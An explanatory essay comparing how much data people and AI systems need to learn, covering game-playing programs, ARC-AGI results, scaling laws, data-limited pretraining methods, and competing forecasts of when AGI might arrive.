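The program does best in games that require quick reactions and give points often, and worst in games where a player must explore a maze or complete many steps before scoring. In nine of the games, no program in Wang and colleagues' comparison matched the human score. People start with an advantage because they already know what a ladder or a key is for.

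The two hours include only real play. EfficientZero V2 also looks ahead through many imagined moves and goes back over its old games as it improves. A person can do this too, but much more slowly. Two hours is the right number for how much experience a learner must collect from the world, but it understates how much the program had to work through to learn.

When nobody limits the data, programs can use vastly more of it. DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games of StarCraft II, about 18 years of play, and then practised against versions of itself. DeepMind did not publish the total length of this practice, but the settings in its paper allow an estimate:

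12 learners × 25,000 new steps per second × 0.369 seconds of game time per step × 44 days ≈ 13,300 years

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league in StarCraft II. A person can become a competitive player in well under a year of play, so AlphaStar had more than 13,000 times as much practice, although it reached a higher standard. This estimate of its practice equals about 420 of Cotra's 32-year lifetimes. Her report gave 10,000 lifetimes, which is 24 times as many.

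The contrast between AlphaStar's 13,300 years of play and EfficientZero V2's two hours shows that the amount of data a famous system used can be a poor guide to how much neural networks need. DeepMind could generate as much StarCraft play as it could pay for, and it had little reason to use less. The contrast doesn't measure how much learning methods improved, because the two systems played different games to different standards.

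### Learning a new puzzle or game

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how efficiently a person or program learns something unfamiliar. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition requires sample efficiency, whereas Sarma and colleagues' definition requires only that AI can do the work.

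In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle usually shows three to five pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average person scores 60% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, and that a panel of experts can solve all of it.

Leading models scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in March 2025. The winner of that year's contest, which limits entrants to modest hardware without internet access, reached 24%. ARC Prize released the results of the 2026 contest on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

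However, the programs learned from more than the four or five examples in each puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues found that the 2025 winners trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%. A person who has never seen such a puzzle usually needs only a couple of minutes to solve one.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026 and consists of simple games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, and must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the scoring compares the number of actions a program takes on each level with the number taken by people who are also new to the game. A score of 100% means the program completed every level at least as efficiently as they did.

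| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other set-up also keeps its earlier reasoning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning, and condensing it when it grew too long, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without any change to the model. Some of the low scores earlier in the year therefore came from the test's software discarding the model's reasoning, and a person who forgot most of their reasoning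 after each move would do badly too.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. On this measure, a leading model now learns an unfamiliar game from less experience than most people do. Running the test cost about $19,000 with the model's reasoning kept and $26,000 without, so the result is evidence of sample efficiency but provides little evidence about compute efficiency.

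### Learning within a prompt and learning by training

GPT-6 Astra learned these games without changing any of its parameters. Everything it discovered was in its prompt, the text and images it worked from. Attention allows a rule the model has written down to affect what it does next. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Simon Frieder's contest entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026), learns in this way. The program tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files outside the prompt that it can reread later. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

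A person who learns a game still knows it the next day, but a model keeps nothing from a prompt after the prompt is gone unless it has saved notes. Developers can train the model further on what it has learned, but Margondai and colleagues point out that training on new things one after another tends to make models lose older abilities. People rarely forget to the same degree when they learn something new.

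The word counts therefore describe pre-training, while the ARC-AGI results measure in-context learning, which draws on what the model learned in pre-training. Frank noted in 2023 that the ability to learn within a prompt seemed to appear only in models with very large training sets. GPT-6 Astra may need fewer moves than a person to understand a new game, but it acquired that ability from far more text than anyone reads. The people it was compared with were adults, who also brought decades of experience to the games.

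Even after pre-training, models need a great deal of data to learn a new skill, which is Patel's best argument that they don't just need more data at the start. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel adds that AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, such as polishing a Word document. A trained office worker would need a short course at most. He gives no measured ratio for a whole skill, but on individual problems the difference is a factor of hundreds or more.

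Training does not always need so much data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes a small transformer that started with random parameters and trained for an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. It learned from only about 1,000 puzzles and no text, a tiny amount of data for a neural network. The answers to the test questions were hidden during training. The model can do only this one kind of puzzle, and it solved 44% of the public test set in the first version of ARC-AGI. Average online workers do much better, solving 77% according to Vahdati and colleagues.

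### The ratios side by side

In this table, a ratio above 1 means the model had more data than the person. The rows on words and senses use DeepSeek's 2026 model, except for LeCun's original estimate.

| What is counted | Person | Model | Model's data ÷ person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age 20, least talkative surroundings | 30 million | 25 trillion | 800,000 |
| Words by age 13, BabyLM figure | 100 million | 25 trillion | 250,000 |
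| Words by age 20, keen reader | 400 million | 25 trillion | 60,000 |
| Words in a lifetime, figure from the Gemini conversation | 1 billion | 25 trillion | 25,000 |
| All senses by adulthood, in tokens | About 100 billion | 33 trillion | 330 |
| Sight by age 4, corrected, against stored text | 86 trillion bytes | 66 trillion bytes | 0.8 |
| Sight by age 12, corrected, against the information in text | 300 trillion bytes | 17 trillion bytes | 0.06 |
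| Sight by age 4, LeCun's original estimate | 1,150 trillion bytes | 20 trillion bytes | 0.02 |
| StarCraft II practice, AlphaStar | Under a year | 13,300 years | More than 13,000 |
| Attempts at one practice problem | One or two | Hundreds to thousands | Hundreds or more |
| Actions to complete a level of an unfamiliar game, GPT-6 Astra | Median of people tested | Fewer on 96% of levels | Below 1 on 96% of levels |

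## Why do people need less data?

There are four common explanations for why people learn from so little data. People may bring better assumptions to a new task, have much larger networks than AI models, or learn by a better method. Text may also have been so cheap that AI companies had little reason to use less of it. Several of these could be true at once, so it matters how much of the gap each can explain. For language, AI models use at least thousands of times as much data as people.

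### What players already know about a new game

A learner's prior is what it assumes about the world before it meets a new task. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such assumptions help people by making a simple game look strange. Players had to fetch a key and carry it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an enemy, but they weren't told the goal. The researchers made several versions with the same layout and shortest route, and a different group of 120 people played each one.

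| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textured background hides what will bear weight | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as a coin for the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the textured background, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
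| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

Knowing that keys open doors helped players less than more general assumptions did. Players did worse when they could no longer assume that a distinct object is worth investigating, or that things that look alike behave alike. When every cue was hidden, they moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

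In a smaller game, forty people finished in about 3,000 key presses on average, and another forty needed about 6,500 when the pictures were disguised. A reinforcement learning program with an extra reward for curiosity took about 4 million with or without the disguise. The disguise therefore reduced people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

Visual cues accounted for a factor of 2 in the small game and 11 in the large one, far less than the gap between people and the program. But players of the disguised games still had many other priors, such as expecting things to fall and the left arrow to move them left. These factors are therefore minimum estimates of how much priors help.

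Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse and gave a program human-like assumptions. Their program, EMPA, assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, that fixed rules govern what happens when two kinds touch, and that some condition ends the game. It looks for the rules that best explain what it has seen. It also plans how to bring about contacts it has not seen yet, to learn the remaining rules quickly.

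The team compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, using an efficiency score that combined the number of levels completed with speed. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the games. DDQN, a standard deep learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two levels and had not solved the other three after a million.

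However, EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it described rules in the same language the designers had used to write the games. With ten kinds of object, that language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games, but a well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the possibilities, so about 125 answers are enough to identify one game.

The result shows that, with good assumptions, a system can learn about as fast as people do without an exotic learning method. But nobody knows how to write down equally good assumptions for the real world. EMPA also relied on deliberate exploration, and it failed badly on many games when Tsividis and colleagues replaced that exploration with random moves.

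### Can the genome hold that much knowledge?

One explanation for people's priors is that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training over hundreds of millions of years. Dwarkesh Patel objects in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to store the result. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, whereas leading models take up terabytes.

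The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter has four possible values, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds 750 million bytes, the figure Cotra used for her genome anchor. That is one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, so genes cannot set each synapse individually, the way training sets each parameter of a model.

This is a strong argument against the idea that babies inherit something like a trained language model. It is much weaker against the idea that they inherit assumptions, because some useful assumptions, such as that similar-looking things behave alike, take very little information to state. A short description can also produce a large structure if the structure repeats the same pattern many times, although it cannot specify every detail independently.

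Patel himself thinks that evolution found good settings for learning, while the equivalent of training parameters still happens within a lifetime. These settings include the loss function, the score that training tries to reduce, such as a language model's error at predicting text. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that loss functions were evolution's more important discovery. Genes might specify, for example, that babies find novelty, food and other people's attention rewarding, as well as rules for how synapses change. None of this would take up much space in the genome, just as the program that trains a model is tiny compared with the model.

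Some evidence suggests that such rewards help. DeepMind's Agent57, a 2020 program that rewarded itself for finding new situations, was the first to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known Atari test. But it needed billions of frames of play, so a reward for novelty does not by itself give a program human sample efficiency. The brain may have a much better set of rewards, but nobody has a complete list of them to test.

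Patel also argues that an inherited head start cannot explain why models need so much data for each new skill after pre-training. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting the 16 years of life before that, he says, the teenager has had 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars.

The distances those cars have driven only partly support this. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, which at 30 miles an hour is 330 million hours, or 3,700 times as much. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles took about 7 million hours, only 74 times as much, although Waymo also trains in simulation. Both companies' networks must be small enough to run on a computer in the car, so they may need more data than larger networks would.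 Still, nobody has a program that can learn from 16 years of general experience and then learn to drive in 20 hours.

### How much data would a larger network save?

Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is about 20 times larger. Larger models learn more from each token, so the brain's size might explain why people need less data.

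A scaling law gives an estimate of how much size can save. DeepMind researchers fitted this one in 2022 while developing Chinchilla:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the model's error at predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is its number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from too little data. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers chose to fit their results.

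Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of training compute and divides it between parameters and data in the best way. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so a 1% increase in parameters means a 1% cut in data. At the best division, the gain from one exactly cancels the loss from the other:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The parameter term is therefore b/a times the data term. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The parameter term disappears, so the data term can rise to 1 + b/a times its old value while the total error stays the same. The data term shrinks in proportion to Dᵇ, so the developer can reduce the data by a factor of:

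(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With DeepMind's constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, an infinitely large network would need about 8.5 times less data. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit to about 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the factor to about 7. With the original constants, a network 20 times larger would need about 4.5 times less data.

Patel reaches a similar figure of about 10 and concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether". If the formula holds, no amount of extra size can close a gap of thousands.

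The calculation assumes that the developer started from the best division of compute between parameters and training tokens, but leading companies usually don't. In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han write that leading models can be up to 100 times "overtrained", meaning trained on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the best division. Companies overtrain because smaller models are cheaper to run. The usual rule for the best division is about 20 tokens per parameter, but Epoch AI lists 91 for Yi-34B and 475 for Nemotron-3-8B, both from 2023.

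An overtrained model has more to gain from extra parameters. By the 2024 constants, DeepSeek's model, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, has a parameter term of 0.092 and a data term of 0.024. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 4.9 times larger for the same loss, and it would need 77 times less data. That is 430 billion tokens, still about 3,200 times the BabyLM figure for a 13-year-old. If all 1.6 trillion of DeepSeek's parameters count, the infinitely large model would need only 8 times less data. Size could therefore explain more of the gap than Patel's calculation suggests, but most of the gap would remain.

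### What the formula leaves out

Chinchilla's formula treats every token as new, but a learner with little data can go over it many times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the formula works poorly in that case. The formula implies that increasing the data from 100 million to 400 million tokens reduces the error by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In the paper's experiments, larger models gained more from the extra text, presumably because a small model cannot absorb all of it.

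One proposed formula makes the value of data depend on the model's size. On held-out results, its typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's formula. It implies that having little text hurts a large model more than a small one, so it doesn't support the argument from size. But it does show that Chinchilla's simpler formula is unreliable for learners like people, who have large brains and see little text.

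Extrapolation is a bigger problem. The models behind the Chinchilla fit had up to about 16 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues' had up to 1.4 billion. A brain with 100 trillion synapses that hears 130 million tokens of language has about 750,000 synapses per token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) used unusually many parameters per token, up to seven. No one has measured what happens at a ratio 100,000 times higher.

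*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2026), a proposal by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, starts from an effect called grokking. A small network learning arithmetic may first memorise all its training examples and fail on new ones. If training continues long enough, the network sometimes begins to get new examples right because it has found a general method.

Gwern suggests that language models are stuck at the memorising stage because memorisation reduces error quickly, and ordinary training then refines that solution instead of finding a better one. He proposes training a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, perhaps more than 100 trillion, on about as much text as BabyLM allows, chosen for variety. Training would repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters. Raising it would push the network out of a memorised solution,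 and lowering it would let the network settle into a more general one.

This would explain why people forget most of what they read but generalise well, while language models can recite whole pages and still make odd mistakes. Gwern compares the models to savants such as Kim Peek, who could not explain many common proverbs despite his extraordinary memory. He also points to evidence that human brains are mostly scaled-up primate brains, which would be surprising if people depended on a special design. But these are analogies, and many other theories could explain the same observations.

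A full test would be expensive but feasible. One pass over 130 million tokens with 100 trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP, less than GPT-3's training. A hundred passes would take slightly less than DeepSeek's. Memory would be harder, since the parameters alone would take up 200 terabytes at 2 bytes each. Gwern suggests starting with small networks on hard arithmetic problems and checking whether their error falls faster with scale than under normal training. He calls the proposal speculative and says that almost nobody has trained language models of more than 10 trillion parameters. The idea is interesting but remains a guess until someone runs the smaller tests.

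### Learning by imagining

People can also think through an action without taking it. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) called planning with a model of the world an essential part of human intelligence and gave the Atari game Frostbite as an example. A competent player given a new goal could probably pursue it with little or no extra practice, because the player already knows how the game works. A program that has only learned which button tends to earn points would have to learn again.

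Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap published in 2025, shows how this can save data. The program first used 2,500 hours of recorded play from the building game Minecraft to learn to predict what the screen would show after each mouse or keyboard action. It then practised inside its own predictions, without playing the real game. When tested in the real game, it became the first program to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings. Getting diamonds takes a long series of steps, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe.

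It succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred attempts, but it clearly outperformed earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. It could also learn most of what actions do from 2,500 hours of video with the players' key presses included for only 100 of them. That is closer to how people learn, since they pick up a great deal from watching others.

Learning from imagined steps saves data but takes more computation. EfficientZero V2 does this too when it plans ahead and goes back over its old games. The brain does something similar. Recordings from rats show brain cells replaying a route through a maze at perhaps 10 to 20 times the original speed. Even at 20 times normal speed, a person's brain could replay a 16-hour day only ten times in eight hours of sleep. So replay might provide ten times more experience, but it cannot provide thousands of times more unless the brain does it far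 faster than those recordings suggest.

Language models mostly learn new skills from real attempts. Patel describes reinforcement learning as using computation to find good attempts and then training the model on them, which works only if the model sometimes succeeds. This is reasonable for programming, because running code is cheap and predicting the result instead would save little. A world model, which predicts the results of actions, would be more valuable for negotiating a contract or running a chemistry laboratory, where each attempt is slow and expensive. No company has published a world model general enough to train a language model across such tasks.

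Models are also bad at continual learning, which means adding new skills without losing old ones. This weakness helps explain why adding a skill to a trained model takes so much data, but not why pre-training needs trillions of tokens.

The brain might also have a better rule for adjusting its connections than the standard training method. Gwern doubts it, because the biologically realistic rules that researchers have proposed since 1949 have performed no better than the standard method, and often worse. But the brain's actual rule is still unknown, and it could be better than all of them.

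### What researchers save when text is scarce

The economic explanation is that AI companies never needed their models to learn from little data. No one would live long enough to become a useful programmer if it required reading every public program on the internet. As Patel points out, a company can train a model on all that code once and spread the cost over billions of conversations. When more text was almost free, using more computation to get by with less of it would have been wasteful.

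Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold a year. Researchers have therefore begun to ask how well a model can do with a fixed amount of text and nearly unlimited compute.

The obvious approach is to train on the same text again. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes are almost as good as new text, but the gains fall quickly after that. Kim and colleagues found that too many passes made models worse, because the models memorised the text instead of learning from it. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, makes memorising harder. Their largest models did best with about 30 times the usual amount. Kim and colleagues then trained several models separately and averaged the predictions, since each model learns something slightly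 different.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) extended this in *q0* by raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles and saving a copy of the model at the end of each one. Each new copy learned partly by imitating the previous copy's predictions. The program then combined the copies, giving more weight to those that improved the group's predictions on text it had set aside. The changing learning rate resembles Gwern's proposal, though at a far smaller scale.

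Other researchers have changed the text itself. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes rewriting each document 32 times. Joining the versions into one long document, or lengthening the original with added explanations, worked better than keeping the versions separate. Xu and colleagues hid random words from the model, so it had to predict the next word from incomplete text.

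| Method | Data saved | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model (Kim and colleagues) | 2.1 times | 8 passes |
| Average of five such models (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75 times | 5 models, 16 passes each |
| Estimated limit with unlimited models and sizes (Kim and colleagues) | 5.2 times | Unlimited |
| Combining saved copies (Mandal and colleagues) | 12.9 times | 960 passes in total |
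| Rewritten documents, kept separate | 1.5 times | 32 versions of each |
| Rewritten or lengthened documents | 1.8 times | 32 generated texts for each |
| Hidden words (Xu and colleagues) | 1.3 times | About twice the work per pass |

The savings can't be compared directly, because the researchers measured them against different starting points. For example, Mandal and colleagues' comparison method, which averaged eight models, already saved a factor of ten on their scale.

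All of them used a lot of computation. Kim and colleagues trained five models, each with 1.4 billion parameters, on 200 million tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a developer with that much text would train one model of 10 million parameters for one pass, using about 11,000 times less computation. Mandal and colleagues made 960 passes over 100 million tokens. One pass over 12.9 times as much new text, with a model of the same size, would take 74 times less computation. This difference helps explain why companies preferred to collect more text.

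Kim and colleagues also report a larger data saving, of 17.5 times, in an experiment that gave an existing model extra training in mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average when combined, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion. But that single model was trained with an earlier team's settings. Changing one of those settings, the number of examples per correction, raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. Better settings might also have improved the model trained on 73 billion tokens, so the 17.5 figure probably overstates the saving.

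Mandal and colleagues' experiment also allows a nearly direct comparison with a child, because 100 million tokens is about 75 million words, similar to the number a 13-year-old has heard. Their best combination of models got 49% on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing gets about 25%. A 13-year-old should do considerably better, but has also had science lessons and years of handling real objects, so the difference can't be attributed to the learning method alone. Still, training on a child's worth of text hundreds of times was not enough to match the score expected of a child.

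### How much remains unexplained?

DeepSeek's training data is 250,000 times the BabyLM figure. On a generous estimate, unlimited model size could reduce that ratio to about 3,200. The savings from combined copies, long documents and hidden words could reduce it another 30-fold, to about 100, if they all multiplied together. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because the limited-data methods already use oversized models and nobody has shown that the savings multiply or that they last at DeepSeek's scale.

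Priors, experience beyond language, and the way people learn would have to explain the remaining factor of 100 or more, and they plausibly could. Good assumptions reduced the data needed by a factor of hundreds or thousands in Tsividis and colleagues' games, and Dreamer 4 reduced it by a factor of 100 by practising in a learned simulation. Some of the extra data also gives models knowledge that no child has. So the gap does not prove that AI lacks some unknown ingredient. But the largest savings come from games, and no one has reproduced them for language, so it is too early to say that researchers know how to close the gap.

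Brain size alone looks least likely to be the full explanation, unless Gwern is right about how very large networks behave. Detailed inherited knowledge is also unlikely, because the genome is probably too small to hold it. Compact inherited assumptions and rewards, planning with a model of the world, and the lack of any incentive to make AI use less data all remain credible explanations.

### Have the leading labs narrowed the gap?

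Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks models have improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data. He and Han tested part of this by training small models with different combinations of public training methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They then compared how much compute each model needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests.

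Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If a developer divides a saving in compute equally between parameters and data, the better models and methods reduced the tokens needed by a factor of only about 1.9 in six years. The two improvements also overlapped, so together they reduced compute by a factor of about 15 rather than 44, the product of the two.

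The experiment is too small to settle what happens at the leading companies. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of DeepSeek's, and Patel and Han acknowledge that some methods help only at larger scales. They also used only public methods. Better text is itself a way to learn more from each token, even if the model has not changed, just as a good textbook helps a student.

Makers of open models catch up with the leading companies within months, which Patel takes as indirect evidence that data matters most. A rival can train on a leading model's answers, but it cannot see the private methods used to build the model. This is suggestive, but methods also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs.

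The labs have made much clearer progress on learning within a prompt, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show. Pre-training, by contrast, has used more and more text, and no leading company has shown it can train a leading model on anything close to as little language as a person hears.

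## What does the data gap imply for when AGI arrives, and what does the record show?

Whether the data gap delays AGI depends on whether AI must learn as efficiently as people before it can do their work and, if so, how soon it could learn that way. People who agree that the gap is real disagree widely on these points. One sees almost no chance of AGI before 2033, while another thinks a single home computer might be enough to train it.

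### The case that AGI is far off

Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of forecasts that AGI will arrive soon, wrote in autumn 2025 that there was "significantly less than a 1 in 1,000 chance" of AGI by the end of 2032, and perhaps less than 1 in 10,000. Bouchard defines AGI as a system that can think, plan, learn and solve problems as people do, and that needs no more data than they do. An AI that did every existing job but needed far more data than people do to learn each one would not meet this definition.

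Bouchard doubts that such an AI is possible anyway, because work keeps changing. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, reached the top league in StarCraft II, but some leading players suspected that its win rate then levelled off because the same few opponents kept playing it and learned how to beat it. AlphaStar could not study them in return. Bouchard compares AlphaStar's 60,000 years of practice with a deliberately high figure of 23 years for a professional, and estimates that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. DeepMind's published settings imply only about 13,300 years of practice, which would lower the ratio to about 580. Even then, AlphaStar would learn far too slowly to keep up with opponents who adapt within days.

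Developers could try to make up the difference with more data, but for many skills little exists. Almost all psychotherapy sessions go unrecorded for privacy reasons, important negotiations happen in private, and there may be no videos at all of someone using an obscure factory machine. Bouchard also cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same factor again as companies already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The calculation assumes methods stay the same. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, as they have in pre-training, the same scale-up would take about 2,000 times less electricity by 2032.

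Bouchard expects a new kind of AI to replace language models eventually, but considers it extremely unlikely that anyone could get from the first idea to AGI within seven years. Steven Byrnes replied that language models were the subject of one or two obscure papers in 2018 and were passing PhD-level exams seven years later. Bouchard answered that they still were not AGI after those seven years. Byrnes's example does not show that seven years would be enough, but to give AGI less than one chance in a thousand, Bouchard has to rule out almost every surprise, which is hard to justify after such a large recent one.

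### A method that nobody has found yet

Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that language models will not become AGI as he uses the term, but his conclusion is much more alarming. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) returns to an older scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. He expects researchers to discover a learning method closer to the brain's, and guesses that human-level AI would then need "something like one consumer gaming GPU" for both training and running. Most people would not see it coming, because the only warning would be some obscure research papers. His median date is somewhat later than 2032, so he and Bouchard disagree more about how confident anyone can be than about the most likely date.

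Byrnes infers all this mostly from his low estimate of how much computation the brain does, which he set out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He has said that human sample efficiency is not his main reason.

His claim about training is more demanding than his claim about running a finished system. The gaming card in his example performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The time it would take to do as much computation as a brain does in a billion seconds, or about 32 years, depends on the brain's speed:

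| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Source of the estimate | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | Byrnes, with his unexplained reduction of 100 | 14 days |
| 10¹³ | Byrnes, from counting synaptic events | 4 years |
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes's "very conservative upper bound" | 38 years |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's best guess | 380 years |

Training on one card is therefore practical only if the lowest estimates are right or the new method needs much less computation than a brain performs during childhood. The data gap shows that some physical system can learn from a child's experience, but not how much computation that system does.

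A common objection is that if a far better method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that large, sudden improvements are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. In a 2025 discussion of his argument, one sceptic added that neuroscientists had been looking for the brain's method for a long time. Another participant replied that the necessary experiments had only just become affordable, estimating that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a human lifetime's computation, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. The same participant gave AGI around a 20% chance of arriving within ten years even if progress on language models stalled.

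### Paying for training once

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies can make a lot of money without closing the data gap, because the cost of training a model is spread across all its copies.

Suppose it costs $50,000 to teach a person a job and 1,000 times as much, or $50 million, to train an AI to do it. If 1,000 copies of the AI do the job, the training costs $50,000 per copy, the same as for a person. With 100,000 copies, it costs $500 per copy. The number of copies needed to break even equals the ratio between the two training costs. An enormous inefficiency therefore matters little for work that many people do in much the same way, but a great deal for knowledge that is useful only in one office for one month.

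Patel doubts that this approach will work for jobs that regularly present unfamiliar problems. He thinks software engineering is one of them, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than when he wrote in 2026. He also points out that a person can learn within hours to operate a humanoid robot by remote control, which suggests that the machines themselves are already useful. But AI has not learned to do complex, open-ended work with them, even from millions of hours of recorded demonstrations.

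According to Patel, the companies' plan for this kind of work is to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. This would work only if an AI that learns inefficiently could do research that leads to one that learns efficiently.

### The case against both extremes

A 2026 essay on sample efficiency rejects both Bouchard's view that AGI is distant and Byrnes's view that it will need very little compute. Its author attributes most of the data gap to unequal comparisons, such as those between an experienced person and a network that starts from nothing, and to companies having had little reason to use less data. The author expects known methods, including practice in a learned simulation and better use of old experience, to close much of the remaining gap.

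Most of these methods save data by doing more computation on each piece of it. The author therefore expects AI that learns like a person to need more computing than today's leading systems, and thinks training an AGI would take at least 1,000 times as much as the best consumer graphics card could provide. If so, governments could still limit AI development by controlling large computing centres. But a finished AGI might be small enough to run on a home computer.

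The author also thinks AI could replace many workers even if it always needed 100 times as much data as they do. People would keep the jobs where automation would cost more than wages, and those where conditions change faster than developers can retrain a model.

Byrnes objects to the way the essay counts experience. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and similar games by playing tens of millions of games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the tens of millions important to understanding how it learned. When people replay a game mentally, they stop paying attention to the world, so imagined practice replaces real experience rather than adding to it. This is a good reason to doubt that such programs learn as people do. It matters less for forecasting, because a company with little data only needs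 a system that can learn from it, however much imagined practice that takes.

### Flying without a bird's efficiency

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the idea that AI must match the brain's efficiency. He imagined a debate in the late 1800s. An optimist predicts that people will fly soon after engines produce as much power for their weight as a bird's muscles. A sceptic replies that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing. Kokotajlo had an assistant collect figures for early engines, and found that powered flight arrived at about the time that engines caught up with bird muscle. Aircraft used far more energy than birds, so much that a bird as inefficient would probably have died quickly.

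Kokotajlo argues that evolution would have made brains efficient even if a larger, cruder network could do the same things. A brain ten times bigger would use ten times as much energy, and an animal that needed a longer childhood to learn would have more chances to be eaten. He concludes that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that AI needs the same efficiency. To argue that a lack of such efficiency will delay AGI, someone would have to show both that AI needs it and that researchers will not achieve it soon after they have enough computing power.

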